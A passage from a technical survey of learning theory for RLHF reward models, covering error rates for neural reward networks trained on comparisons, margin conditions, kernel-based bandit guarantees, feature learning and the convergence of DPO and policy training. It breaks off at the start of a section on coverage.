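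A reward may depend on many inputs but combine them in a simple way. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, assumes that the true function is a composition $g_q\circ\dots\circ g_0$. Each component of $g_i$ has smoothness $\beta_i$ and depends on at most $t_i$ variables. Up to logarithmic factors, the best-fitting network of suitable size has squared error

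$$\max_i\; n^{-2\beta_i^*/(2\beta_i^*+t_i)},\qquad \beta_i^*=\beta_i\prod_{\ell>i}\min(\beta_\ell,1).$$

The exponent no longer contains the raw dimension $d$. The slowest stage determines the rate, and a rough later stage reduces the effective smoothness of every stage before it.

Suppose a reward depends on 100 inputs, but only through three intermediate scores, each computed from four of the inputs. If every function involved has smoothness 2, the rate is $n^{-4/8}$ for the intermediate scores and $n^{-4/7}$ for the final combination. The slower rate, $n^{-4/8}$, determines the overall error, so halving the squared error takes 4 times as much data, compared with 67 million times as much for a general function of 100 inputs with the same smoothness. If the final combination had smoothness only 1/2, like a square root near zero, the overall rate would be $n^{-1/4}$ and halving the error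 would take 16 times as much data.

The developer doesn't need to know which inputs feed which score, but the network needs roughly the right number of nonzero weights, which depends on the unknown smoothness. Schmidt-Hieber also proves a matching lower bound, up to logarithms, for compositions that do not add dimensions at later stages, so the rate can't be improved much for these functions. These results don't establish whether human judgements of text have this structure. Schmidt-Hieber calls it conceivable that problems on which networks do well have it.

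### A rate for networks fitted to comparisons

These results are for numerical scores. Luo and colleagues derive a rate for comparisons, without assuming any compositional structure. Their main assumptions are:

- Every prompt has the same finite set $\mathcal A$ of possible responses, and the prompts are points in $[0,1]^d$ drawn from a distribution with a density.
- For each response, the true reward is bounded and Hölder smooth with index $\beta$ as a function of the prompt.
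- Verdicts follow a known model such as Bradley–Terry, and the pairs in the data connect all the responses well enough.

Let $\ell(r)$ be the expected log-likelihood of a verdict under reward model $r$, and $\hat\ell(r)$ its average over the data. The proof begins by splitting the shortfall of the fitted model:

$$\ell(r^*)-\ell(\hat r)\;\le\;2\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}|\ell(r)-\hat\ell(r)|\;+\;\inf_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[\ell(r^*)-\ell(r)\big].$$

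The supremum is the stochastic error. It appears twice because the fitted model can look better on the data than it is, and the best model in the class can look worse. The infimum is the approximation error, which would be zero under exact realisability.

Luo and colleagues keep the width of the network fixed as the data grow and increase only the depth $D$. Deepening is cheaper, since the number of weights grows linearly with depth but quadratically with width. Apart from logarithms, the stochastic error is then of order $D/\sqrt n$ and the approximation error of order $D^{-2\beta/d}$. Both are of order $n^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}$ when $D$ is of order $n^{d/(2d+4\beta)}$. Dividing by the curvature of the log-likelihood turns the shortfall into a squared error in reward,

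$$\varepsilon^2\;\lesssim\;n^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)},$$

where $\varepsilon^2$ now sums the squared errors over all responses to a prompt and averages over prompts.

The theorem specifies the architecture exactly, but the resulting network is impractically large. For $d=10$, $\beta=2$ and 10,000 comparisons, the width is $114\times9\times10^3$, or about a million units, and the network has about 40,000 layers. The theorem shows how the size should scale, but its constants come from an approximation theorem and are far larger than practice requires. The networks in the simulations of Luo and colleagues had at most 4,096 units per layer and 13 layers.

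### Why the exponent is half the classical one

Luo and colleagues prove a squared-error bound with exponent $\beta/(d+2\beta)$, half the classical exponent of $2\beta/(d+2\beta)$. For $d=10$ and $\beta=2$, halving their bound takes $2^7=128$ times as many comparisons, rather than about 11 times as many at the classical rate.

The slow rate comes from two loose steps in the proof, not from the use of comparisons. One is the bound on the stochastic error, which applies Hoeffding's inequality to the log-likelihood and so gives a square-root rate. As with squared loss, the variance of the excess loss shrinks as a candidate approaches the truth, so using Bernstein's inequality instead could replace $D/\sqrt n$ by roughly $D^2/n$.

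The approximation step is loose in a similar way. It assumes that the log-likelihood falls in proportion to the distance from $r^*$. But the expected log-likelihood has zero slope at its maximum, $r^*$, so a small error $e$ lowers it by only about $e^2$. Luo and colleagues use this fact only later, when they convert the shortfall to squared error. With both steps tightened, the two terms become $D^2/n$ and $D^{-4\beta/d}$. The same depth balances them and gives the classical rate.

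### Near-ties and the margin condition

A reward error does no harm unless it changes which response comes first, and small errors can change that only when two responses are nearly tied. Luo and colleagues therefore assume that near-ties are rare. For every rival of the best response and every $t$ between 0 and 1/2, their margin condition is

$$P_x\!\left(\text{best response beats the rival with probability at most } \tfrac12+t\right)\;\le\;c\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)},$$

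where the probability $P_x$ is over prompts and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=0$ the condition is empty. If the best response's win probability is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the condition holds with $\alpha=1/2$ and $c=2$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, near-ties all but vanish. Under Bradley–Terry, the condition implies the same kind of limit on small gaps in reward.

To see how this helps, pick a threshold $\eta$ and divide the prompts by how much reward the chosen response loses.

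1. Where the loss is positive but at most $\eta$, the prompt has a near-tie. The condition makes such prompts rare, so together they contribute at most a multiple of $\eta\cdot\eta^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}=\eta^{1/(1-\alpha)}$.
2. Where the loss is above $\eta$, the reward errors on the best and chosen responses must add up to more than $\eta$. By Markov's inequality this happens with probability at most a multiple of $\varepsilon^2/\eta^2$, and each such prompt loses at most the full reward range.

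Choosing $\eta$ to balance the two contributions bounds the regret by a multiple of $(\varepsilon^2)^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$. Combined with the rate for $\varepsilon^2$, the regret is of order

$$n^{-\beta/((d+2\beta)(3-2\alpha))}.$$

For $d=10$ and $\beta=2$, the exponent without a margin is 1/21, so halving the regret bound takes $2^{21}$, or about 2 million, times as many comparisons. A million comparisons reduce the factor $n^{-1/21}$ only to 0.52. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the exponent rises to 1/7 and this multiple falls to $2^7 = 128$.

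Much of that contrast arises because the second step of the proof counts every large error as a loss of the full reward range. The loss on a prompt is at most the sum of the errors on the two responses involved, and using this bound instead gives regret of order $(\varepsilon^2)^{1/(2-\alpha)}$. With no margin, this is $\varepsilon$, as in the basic three-step argument. The table shows the factor by which the number of comparisons must grow to halve the regret bound when $d=10$ and $\beta=2$.

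| Margin | Luo and colleagues | With the tighter regret step | With the classical squared-error rate as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\alpha=0$) | 2.1 million | 16,384 | 128 |
| $\alpha=1/2$ | 16,384 | 1,448 | 38 |
| $\alpha\to1$ | 128 | 128 | 11 |

A margin helps in every column, by a factor of about 16,000 in the published bound and about 11 in the tightest one. The published theorem therefore greatly exaggerates how much clear preferences help.

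The condition comes from classification theory. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, proved that a method that estimates probabilities and then picks the likelier label can have excess error that falls faster than $1/n$. Choosing the response with the highest fitted reward is a rule of the same type.

Taken literally, the condition looks doubtful for language models. The best answer to a prompt usually has a paraphrase that is almost as good, so nearly every prompt has a near-tie. These near-ties lower $\alpha$, even though choosing the paraphrase would lose almost no reward. The condition is more plausible for a short list of distinct candidates.

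### What the simulations test

Luo and colleagues ran two simulations with ten-dimensional prompts and two responses each. The true reward of one response was

$$2\sin\!\Big(4\sum_{i=1}^{10}w_i\sin(x_i)\Big),$$

with random weights $w_i$, and the other response had the opposite reward. Each network trained on 16,384 comparisons.

The first simulation varied the architecture from 4 to 4,096 units per layer and from 3 to 13 layers, with 50 repetitions of each. Regret fell and then rose as networks grew, as expected from the trade-off. A broad range of sizes did nearly as well as the best one, so a developer would not need to know the reward's smoothness precisely.

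The second simulation used a network with 4 layers of 64 units each. For between 10% and 80% of the training comparisons, Luo and colleagues redrew the win probabilities at random between 40% and 60%. Regret was higher and more variable when more comparisons were redrawn. Both patterns also appeared with the Thurstonian model and with two other reward functions.

Neither simulation tests the exponents, because both keep the number of comparisons fixed. The chosen reward is also much easier to learn than the theorem's worst case. It applies one smooth function to a sum of one-variable functions, so by Schmidt-Hieber's result the rate for a suitable network need not depend on the ten dimensions. The second simulation is also weak evidence about margins, because the redrawn verdicts carry no information about which response is better. At 80% contamination the network has only a fifth as many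 useful comparisons, which would by itself raise regret even though the true reward gaps stay the same.

### Reward networks on embeddings

This theory assumes a fixed set of responses, but nearly every response is new when developers train reward models. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) instead assumes that a known embedding maps any prompt and response to a vector in $[0,1]^d$, and that the true reward is a Hölder smooth function of that vector. Because the same network scores both responses in a comparison, the error rate depends on $d$ rather than $2d$, the combined dimension of the pair.

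They measure error by the average KL divergence from the true win probabilities to the fitted ones, which equals the log-likelihood shortfall above. They cap the log-ratio inside it at a constant, following *Convergence rates of deep ReLU networks for multiclass classification* (2021), because the divergence would otherwise be infinite if the network gave even a single verdict probability zero.

The rate depends on how lopsided the comparisons are. Suppose the chance that a compared pair has a win probability below $t$ for either response is at most $Ct^{\nu}$, for some $\nu$ between 0 and 1. Then the error is of order

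$$n^{-(1+\nu)\beta/((1+\nu)\beta+d)},$$

up to logarithms. At $\nu=1$ this is the classical rate, which confirms that comparisons themselves do not halve the exponent. For $d=10$ and $\beta=2$, halving the error takes 11 times as many comparisons at $\nu=1$ and 64 times at $\nu=0$, against 128 times in the bound by Luo and colleagues.

Any bounded reward satisfies the condition with $\nu=1$. If no reward gap exceeds $R_{\max}$, the weaker response always wins with probability at least $1/(1+e^{R_{\max}})$, so $C=1+e^{R_{\max}}$ suffices. The exponential dependence on the reward range has therefore moved into the constant, and Sun and colleagues likewise conclude that raters should compare responses of fairly similar quality. This doesn't contradict the margin condition, which requires the *best* response to win clearly, because a win rate of 80% would suit both theorems.

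Their result applies to responses that never occurred in the data, and even to comparisons between responses to different prompts. Such comparisons could in principle fix the constant that is otherwise free for each prompt, although a rater may find it hard to say whether a poem is better than a proof. However, the theorem bounds the error only on pairs like those in the data, and Sun and colleagues do not derive a bound on regret.

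Using an embedding also reintroduces a form of the realisability assumption. If the embedding gives a correct and an incorrect answer the same vector, no function of that vector can separate them, however large the network. A richer embedding makes this less likely but increases $d$. With 2,048 coordinates and $\beta=2$, halving the error at the classical rate takes $2^{513}$ times as much data. Reward models on embeddings of that size work in practice, so they must benefit from structure that the smoothness assumption leaves out.

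Sun and colleagues also argue that developers don't need to predict win probabilities, since choosing a response requires only the correct order. They prove that if a model agrees closely enough with raters, it also orders most pairs correctly, but the requirements are strict. In one numerical case, if the model matches 99.95% of the raters' verdicts and the raters are right at least 99.5% of the time on nearly all pairs, the theorem guarantees that the model orders about 91% of pairs correctly. Reward models match only about 70% of human verdicts, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

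### A fixed lead for the best response

Much faster rates are possible when the reward has a simple form and the best response's reward exceeds that of every other response by a fixed margin. Chen and Tan's *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* assumes finitely many prompts and responses, a unique best response to each prompt, and a bounded reward that is linear in known features.

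The simplest case is one prompt with two responses and a reward gap of 1. The better response wins 73% of comparisons, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that it fails to win a majority of $n$ comparisons is at most $e^{-0.107n}$. This bound is 0.5% after 50 comparisons and 0.002% after 100. Doubling the data squares the bound, whereas it would only divide a polynomial bound by a constant.

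When the data compare two responses only indirectly, the algorithm estimates their reward gap from the pairs that raters did compare. It clips each pair's win rate to the range that the reward bound allows, converts it to log odds, and adds up the log odds with the weights that give the desired gap with the least variance. If raters compare A with C half the time and B with C the other half, the gap between A and B is the sum of two estimates that each use half the data. Its variance term is $1/0.5+1/0.5=4$, compared with 1 for direct comparisons, so the method needs about four times as many comparisons.

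Let $\gamma$ be this variance term for a rival and $\Delta$ its gap to the best response. The difficulty of the whole problem is $H=\max\gamma/\Delta^2$, taken over all prompts and rivals, and for large enough $n$ the expected regret is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{n}{c\,H}\right),$$

where $c$ depends only on the bound on rewards. A gap ten times smaller requires 100 times as much data. Chen and Tan also prove a lower bound of the same form. For a broad set of problems, they construct a near twin in which the formerly best response is no longer the best, and no method can do much better than this rate on both. If the comparisons don't determine some gap at all, even through the features, then no method can drive the regret to zero on every problem consistent with the data.

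The exponential bound is compatible with the usual worst-case rate of $n^{-1/2}$ because it holds the gap fixed while $n$ grows. In a worst-case bound, the problem can change with $n$. The hardest problem has a gap of about $1/\sqrt n$, which is small enough that mistakes remain likely and large enough that each mistake reduces the reward by about $1/\sqrt n$.

Luo and colleagues get only a polynomial rate even as $\alpha$ approaches 1, because their proof bounds the average squared error over prompts. That average can be small even when the error on a few prompts is large. With finitely many prompts and a linear reward, the estimates of all the reward gaps become accurate together. But this requires exact realisability, which the smoothness assumption was meant to avoid.

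### Rewards that are smooth in some places and sharp in others

Hölder smoothness describes a function by its roughest point. A reward that is nearly flat over most responses and drops sharply where an answer becomes wrong therefore counts as rough everywhere. Besov spaces measure smoothness on average instead. In one version, a function has smoothness $s\le1$ if

$$\Big(\int |f(z+h)-f(z)|^p\,dz\Big)^{1/p}\le K\,|h|^{s}$$

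for every small shift $h$. (Higher smoothness needs differences of higher order, and the full definition has a third parameter for fine distinctions.) A function on $[0,1]$ that jumps from 0 to 1 is not even continuous, so it has no positive Hölder index. A shift by $h$ changes it only on an interval of length $h$, which makes the integral equal to $h$. The function therefore has smoothness 1 when $p=1$.

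*Inference-time Alignment with Rewards in Besov Spaces*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies this idea to systems that generate several responses and use a reward model to choose among them. It proves that neural networks perform better than linear estimators, which fit a weighted sum of features fixed in advance, because networks learn their features from the data.

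The jump shows why. A fixed-feature method might divide $[0,1]$ into $m$ equal bins and average the scores in each. The bin that contains the jump can add $1/(4m)$ to the mean squared error, and if the noise has variance 1/4, sampling adds $m/(4n)$. With 10,000 samples the best choice is 100 bins, for a total of 0.005. All the bins have to be narrow because they are fixed in advance and the jump could be in any of them. Two ReLU units can form a steep ramp, and training can move it to the jump. The network then has only a position and two levels to estimate, which gives an error of order $1/n$, or around 0.0001.

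Schmidt-Hieber found a similar gap for a reward that applies one unknown function to the sum of $d$ inputs. If that function has smoothness 1 and $d=10$, a suitable network has squared error of order $n^{-2/3}$, up to logarithms. Estimators built from fixed wavelets, which are localised waves of various widths, can do no better than $n^{-1/6}$. Halving the error takes about 2.8 times as much data with the network and 64 times as much with wavelets.

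Higuchi and colleagues study the harder question of how a network finds useful features, for a reward that depends on a Gaussian input only through its position along one hidden direction. Their network first learns the direction, then fits its output layer. Both stages give more weight to samples with high reward, because a KL-regularised policy exponentiates the reward and errors at high rewards therefore affect it most. The weighting also changes how much information the samples give the first layer about the hidden direction.

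Another way to concentrate on high rewards is to collect new data where rewards are high. *Inference-time Alignment with Rewards in Besov Spaces* analyses a method that repeatedly samples responses from the current policy and refits the reward model to their scores. It proves that repeating these steps improves the regret, especially when the reward has local structure. Suppose the best responses lie in a region with probability 1% under the reference policy. About 100 of the first 10,000 scored responses fall in that region. If the resulting policy puts half its probability there, the next 10,000 responses add about 5,000 more, and the stochastic error of an average over the region becomes about seven times smaller. This only works if the first fit is accurate enough to shift the policy towards the region, and every round needs newly scored responses.

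## The assumption that training finds the best-fitting network

The error rates above apply to the network that fits the data best. Developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A network's loss is not convex in its weights, so gradient descent can stop at a poor fit.

Suppose the class consists of the functions $\max(0,wz)$ with a single weight $w$, the input $z$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, and the true reward has $w=1$. Realisability holds exactly, but if training starts at $w=-1$, the output and its derivative with respect to $w$ are zero for every input. The weight therefore never changes, and the mean squared error stays at 1/3 however many samples there are.

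Theorems usually assume that training finds the best-fitting network. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) makes this assumption explicitly in its main comparison, where the learner has an oracle that solves every optimisation problem exactly.

### The extra term

The least-squares proof uses the assumption when it puts the average excess loss of the fitted model $\hat r$ on the data at or below zero. Suppose instead that training stops with an average loss at most $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ above the lowest in the class. The average excess loss is then at most $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, and the rest of the Bernstein argument gives

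$$\varepsilon^2\;\le\;2\,\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\frac{16}{3}\cdot\frac{R_{\max}^2\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}.$$

In the earlier example with 10,000 samples and a reward range of 1, the second term is 0.009. An optimisation error of 0.01 raises the bound to 0.029, and more data cannot bring it below 0.02.

However, the proof only requires $\hat r$ to fit the data at least as well as the true reward does. A large network that has partly fitted the noise may meet this condition even if a better fit exists.

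### Very wide networks as fixed kernels

One way to prove that gradient descent succeeds is to make the network extremely wide. Let $\theta_0$ be the random initial weights and $g(x)$ the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$, where $x$ now stands for a prompt and response together. Near $\theta_0$, the network is approximately linear in its weights:

$$f(x;\theta)\;\approx\;f(x;\theta_0)+\langle g(x),\theta-\theta_0\rangle.$$

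In a wider network, each weight has to move less to fit the data, so this approximation holds better throughout training. Training then amounts to linear regression on the fixed features $g(x)$. The loss is convex, so gradient descent reaches the minimum. The inner product of two inputs' features, suitably scaled, is called the neural tangent kernel and measures how similar the inputs are to the network.

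Zhou, Li and Gu (2019), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, build a guarantee on this idea for a bandit problem. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner sees $K$ possible actions, picks one and observes a noisy score. Their algorithm, NeuralUCB, picks the action with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. The theorem bounds the true reward and assumes sub-Gaussian noise, as usual, and adds three conditions:

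1. The kernel matrix $H$, which holds the similarities between all $TK$ inputs, has no eigenvalue below some $\lambda_0>0$. This is true for some $\lambda_0$ as long as no two inputs are parallel vectors.
2. The quantity $h^\top H^{-1}h$ is bounded, where $h$ lists the true rewards of those inputs. This follows if the reward has a bounded norm in the kernel's function space.
3. The width is at least a polynomial in $T$, $K$, $1/\lambda_0$ and the depth $L$.

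Leaving out logarithms, the total regret is then of order

$$\sqrt{\tilde d\,T}\,\sqrt{\max(\tilde d,\;h^\top H^{-1}h)},$$

where the effective dimension $\tilde d$ is roughly the number of feature directions that the inputs explore. The full bound also contains an optimisation error, which shrinks exponentially with the number of gradient steps. About $TL$ steps per round make it negligible, up to logarithms and the strength of the regularisation, and this number does not depend on the width.

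The first condition replaces realisability, because the linearised network can match any rewards on a finite set of inputs if $H$ is invertible. This is why Zhou and colleagues say they assume nothing about the reward except that it is bounded. But the second condition still restricts the reward. If two inputs have similarity 0.99 with each other and 1 with themselves, $h^\top H^{-1}h$ is about 1 when both have reward 1, but about 50 when one has reward 1 and the other 0. The earlier calculation and its copy with one wrong digit could easily form such a pair. The smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ of this $2\times2$ matrix is 0.01, and one of the width requirements grows like $1/\lambda_0^4$, which is 100 million here.

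Even the effective dimension can make the bound useless. According to *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022), early bounds of the form $\Gamma\sqrt T$, where $\Gamma$ is a similar measure of complexity, could grow faster than $T$ for ReLU networks. A later variant of the algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{\Gamma T}$. If $\Gamma$ grows like $T^{0.6}$, this second bound grows like $T^{0.8}$. The first grows like $T^{1.1}$, which is worse than assuming a fixed loss in every round.

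*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to comparisons. It bounds the error in the estimated reward gap between every available pair of actions, under similar kernel conditions and with a factor that depends on the logistic function's smallest slope. The proof sets the gradient of the training loss exactly to zero, so it removes the non-convexity but still assumes that training runs to completion.

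These theorems require networks far wider than is practical. For a two-layer network and 10,000 rounds, one condition of Zhou and colleagues requires about $10^{34}$ units, ignoring constants and logarithms. Verma and colleagues bound the error from linearisation by a multiple of $m^{-1/6}T^{4/3}$ for width $m$, so reducing it to the order of $1/T$ requires a width of order $T^{14}$, or $10^{56}$ for the same number of rounds. In *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2020), the corresponding regret term is $m^{-1/6}T$, and reducing it to $\sqrt T$ requires a width of $T^3$, or $10^{12}$. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues used networks with 20 or 100 hidden units, and Verma and colleagues used 50 per layer. Zhou and colleagues say that their width requirement is probably not tight.

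### What a fixed kernel cannot learn

The more serious objection is that such a network does not learn features. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) cites results showing that the kernel of a wide enough network stays close to its value at random initialisation throughout training. The labels determine how the network weights its features, but have almost no effect on the features themselves.

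As with the fixed bins and wavelets in the previous section, this can be extremely wasteful. Suppose the reward depends on 1,000 inputs only through the fourth power of their projection onto one unknown direction. A network that finds the direction needs to estimate about 1,000 numbers. Representing this reward for every possible direction with fixed features requires about 42 billion features.

Zhou and colleagues tested a version of their algorithm that uses only the fixed features $g(x)$, and it had higher regret than the fully trained network. This is not quite a fair test of the kernel theory, because the network in the synthetic problems had 20 hidden units and 420 weights, and 420 random features only roughly approximate the kernel of a very wide network. Still, they acknowledge that the kernel theory has limitations and leave an analysis beyond it to future work.

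### Learning one hidden direction

The network that Higuchi and colleagues train in two stages does change its features. Its input is a vector $x$ with $d$ independent standard normal coordinates, and the true reward is

$$r^*(x)=\sigma^*(\langle\theta^*,x\rangle),$$

where $\theta^*$ is a hidden direction of length 1 and $\sigma^*$ is an unknown polynomial that is bounded above. Statisticians call this a single-index model. The labels are numerical scores with bounded noise. The network has one hidden layer of $N$ neurons, each with its own direction $w_j$.

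**Finding the direction.** Stochastic gradient descent updates the directions $w_j$, using a fresh sample at each step, while the output weights stay fixed at small random values. The updates weight each sample by $e^{y/\beta_1}$, where $y$ is its score and $\beta_1$ is the feature-learning temperature. The difficulty is increasing a typical neuron's overlap with the hidden direction, $\langle w_j,\theta^*\rangle$, from its initial value of only about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.03 for $d=1000$.

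The number of samples needed to escape depends on the lowest-degree component of the training signal when it is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials ($u$, $u^2-1$, $u^3-3u$ and so on), which are uncorrelated under the normal distribution. If the lowest degree is $p$, escape takes about $d$ samples when $p=1$ and about $d^{\,p-1}$ when $p\ge 2$. For example, $\sigma^*(u)=-(u^4-6u^2+3)$ is bounded above by 6 and is the degree-4 Hermite polynomial with its sign flipped, so training on the plain scores would need about $d^3$ samples, or a billion for $d=1000$.

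With exponential weights, the first-layer update instead uses $y\,e^{y/\beta_1}=y+y^2/\beta_1+\dots$, and the square of this $\sigma^*$ does have a component of degree 2. The required number of samples therefore falls to $\beta_1^2d$, up to logarithms and constants. A very high $\beta_1$ makes the weights nearly uniform and the useful signal faint, while Higuchi and colleagues argue that a very low one would concentrate training on a few misleading high scores. They prove that for any fixed $\beta_1$ above a threshold independent of $d$, a constant fraction of neurons align with $\theta^*$.

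Once the directions are frozen, training adds random biases to the neurons and fits the output weights to new samples by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. This problem is convex, so its minimum is easy to find. Each sample again has an exponential weight, but this time it uses the deployment temperature $\beta_2$, at which the policy will use the reward. $\beta_2$ can be much lower than $\beta_1$ because the features don't depend on $\beta_2$.

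The proof therefore analyses the training procedure instead of assuming that it succeeds, with two exceptions. The first stage keeps only the leading part of the gradient and drops the part that depends on the network's current output. Higuchi and colleagues also assume that the final policy exactly maximises estimated reward minus the KL penalty.

### Why a lower deployment temperature amplifies error

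The guarantee compares the learned policy with the regularised policy for the true reward at some target temperature $\beta^*$. Let $n$ be the number of samples in the second stage, and suppose that the aligned neurons have an overlap of at least $1-\omega$ with the hidden direction. For a reward with an ordinary rounded peak and low enough temperatures, the gap in average true reward is at most of order

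$$|\beta^*-\beta_2|+\beta_2+D\left[\beta_2^{-7/4}\Big(\frac1N+\omega\Big)+\beta_2^{-11/8}(\delta n)^{-1/4}\right]$$

with probability at least $1-4\delta$. The first term is the cost of deploying at the wrong temperature, and the second comes from a truncation explained below. $D$ is a coverage factor for the policies between the ideal one and the learned one. In the square brackets, the first term is approximation error and the second is stochastic error.

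Lowering $\beta_2$ increases the stochastic error in two ways. The policy contains $e^{\hat r/\beta_2}$, so halving the temperature doubles the effect of any reward error on the log-probabilities. Since the error falls only with the fourth root of $n$, offsetting this takes 16 times as many samples. The exponential weights also concentrate on scores within about $\beta_2$ of the maximum, and halving the temperature reduces the number of samples in that range by a factor of about 2.8. Offsetting both effects takes about 45 times as many samples.

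Weighting by observed scores is idealised. Higuchi and colleagues also analyse weights computed from an earlier, frozen reward model, which they consider closer to practice. If that model's estimates are too high in some small region, the regression concentrates on that region. The exponents in the bound then grow with the dimension of the space that $\theta^*$ and the neurons' directions span. In the table, this dimension is 10 and $D$ is fixed, although $D$ may also grow as the temperature falls.

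| Deployment temperature | Approximation error, score weights | Samples to offset the rise in stochastic error, score weights | The same, frozen-model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 3.4 times larger | 45 times as many | 16,000 times as many |
| Divided by 10 | 56 times larger | 316,000 times as many | $10^{14}$ times as many |

The last column gives a worst case, and the exponent is smaller if the frozen model has a single rounded peak. But in the version Higuchi and colleagues write out, the frozen model still has the random output weights from the first stage, so it does not reliably show which responses are good.

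They recommend choosing the temperature that minimises the remaining terms while keeping the learning error tolerable. More neurons and samples keep that error tolerable at lower temperatures. The bound cannot give a numerical value, because $D$ is unknown and some of the hidden constants depend on the number of neurons.

The price of analysing feature learning is a set of restrictive assumptions:

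- **Gaussian inputs.** The argument depends on Hermite polynomials being uncorrelated, which is a property of the normal distribution. Representations of real text need not follow it.
- **One hidden direction.** A reward that combines accuracy, tone and brevity would generally need several. Higuchi and colleagues leave this case to future work.
- **Polynomials bounded above.** Any such polynomial, unless constant, falls to minus infinity in both directions. The reward therefore cannot keep rising with the hidden feature or level off. The neurons' activation function must be a polynomial bounded above as well, which excludes ReLU.
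- **Truncation.** The learned policy gives zero probability to inputs outside a ball in the space of learned directions. Without this restriction, a fitted polynomial could rise so fast far from the data that the regularised policy would not exist.

### Gradient descent on comparisons

For comparisons, the strongest convergence results concern models simpler than a full network. Nika and colleagues study rewards that are linear in known features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in features, up to normalisation. They show that the DPO loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition,

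$$\tfrac12\|\nabla\ell(\theta)\|^2\;\ge\;\mu\,\big(\ell(\theta)-\min\ell\big)$$

for some $\mu>0$, where $\ell$ is the loss. The gradient can then vanish only at a minimum, and each step of gradient descent removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining excess loss.

With $n$ comparisons and $t$ steps, optimisation error adds a term to the regret bound of order $(1-1/n)^t+e^{-t}/\beta$ for RLHF and $\frac1\beta(1-\beta/n)^t$ for DPO, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. For 10,000 comparisons and $\beta=0.1$, reducing these expressions to 0.01 takes about 46,000 steps for RLHF and 690,000 for DPO. These are upper bounds without their constants, so they do not prove that DPO is slower. The logistic loss is convex in this setting, so the result does not address the non-convexity of networks.

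*The Role of Preference Data and Unembeddings in the Convergence Rate* uses a parameterisation closer to that of real language models and also assumes realisability. It proves that gradient descent on the DPO loss converges exponentially fast and that the learned reward differences approach the true ones. The speed depends on the conditioning of the prompt representations and on which responses raters compare. In a graph where responses are points and comparisons are lines between them, the speed depends on the largest number of lines at any point and on the algebraic connectivity, which is low when the points are only loosely linked.

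Poorly connected comparisons slow training as well as making the estimates noisier. For example, a model might have a separate reward parameter for each of ten responses, with all rewards starting equal. If raters compare every pair equally often, gradient descent with a suitable step size corrects all errors at the same rate. But if they compare only neighbours in a chain, the slowest error to shrink loses about 1/40 of its size per step.

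Other properties of the data affect training. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, show that DPO's possible solutions and its convergence depend on which responses the sampling distribution contains and how good they are. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) relates the speed of weight updates to how far apart the distributions of preferred and rejected responses are.

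A best-fitting model may not exist. If one response wins every comparison with another, a larger reward gap always fits the data better. When gradient descent is applied directly to the gap, the gap grows roughly like the logarithm of training time, reaching about 7 after 1,000 units of time and 14 after a million. The estimate then depends on when training stops, unless the function class limits the reward range.

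### Training the policy directly

The results of Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, concern the other optimisation problem, which is training the policy. They assume that the learner observes true rewards, so there is no reward model to fit. The true reward is $\langle\theta^*,\phi(x,y)\rangle$ for known features $\phi$, and the policy has the regularised form with its own parameter $\theta$ in place of $\theta^*$. If the KL penalty has weight 1, the gradient of the objective on the training prompts is

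$$V(\theta)\,(\theta^*-\theta),$$

where $V(\theta)$ is the covariance of the features under the current policy, averaged over those prompts. When the gradient is zero, $\theta$ can differ from $\theta^*$ only in directions that do not affect the policy on the training prompts. Every stationary point is therefore optimal for those prompts, even though the objective is not concave.

For new prompts, Li and colleagues also assume that the directions present in the training data cover the features of every prompt and response, apart from a remainder that shrinks as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts. After $T$ steps, the regret, including the KL penalty, is then of order $T^{-1/4}+n^{-1/2}$ for gradient ascent on all prompts at once and $T^{-1/8}+n^{-1/2}$ for stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one prompt per step.

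Matching the statistical error takes $n^2$ steps with full gradients and $n^4$ with stochastic gradients. With 10,000 prompts, that is 100 million passes through the whole dataset, or $10^{16}$ single-prompt steps. Both guarantees apply to the step at which the full gradient was smallest, not to the last one. Finding that step requires computing full gradients, which the stochastic method is meant to avoid. In simulations with 24 and 32 features, regret fell with more prompts and more steps, as the theorems predict.

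The constants also depend on the smallest positive eigenvalue of $V(\theta)$, which can be tiny. Suppose a prompt has two responses and the policy gives the better one a probability of 0.01%. The variance under that policy, and therefore the factor multiplying $\theta^*-\theta$, is about 2,500 times smaller than if both responses were equally likely. Gradient ascent would still reach the optimum eventually, but the policy could keep producing the worse response for a very long time.

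## Coverage: how far the data reach the policy being judged

Coverage is the assumption that the data contain enough of a policy's responses for the reward model's accuracy to carry over to that policy.

### The transfer inequality

Fix a prompt. Let $e(y)$ be the reward model's error on response $y$, let $\varepsilon^2$ be its mean squared error under the reference policy, and let $w(y)=\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the density ratio of the policy $\pi$ under judgement. Written out in full, the Cauchy–Schwarz step from the earlier outline of the proof is

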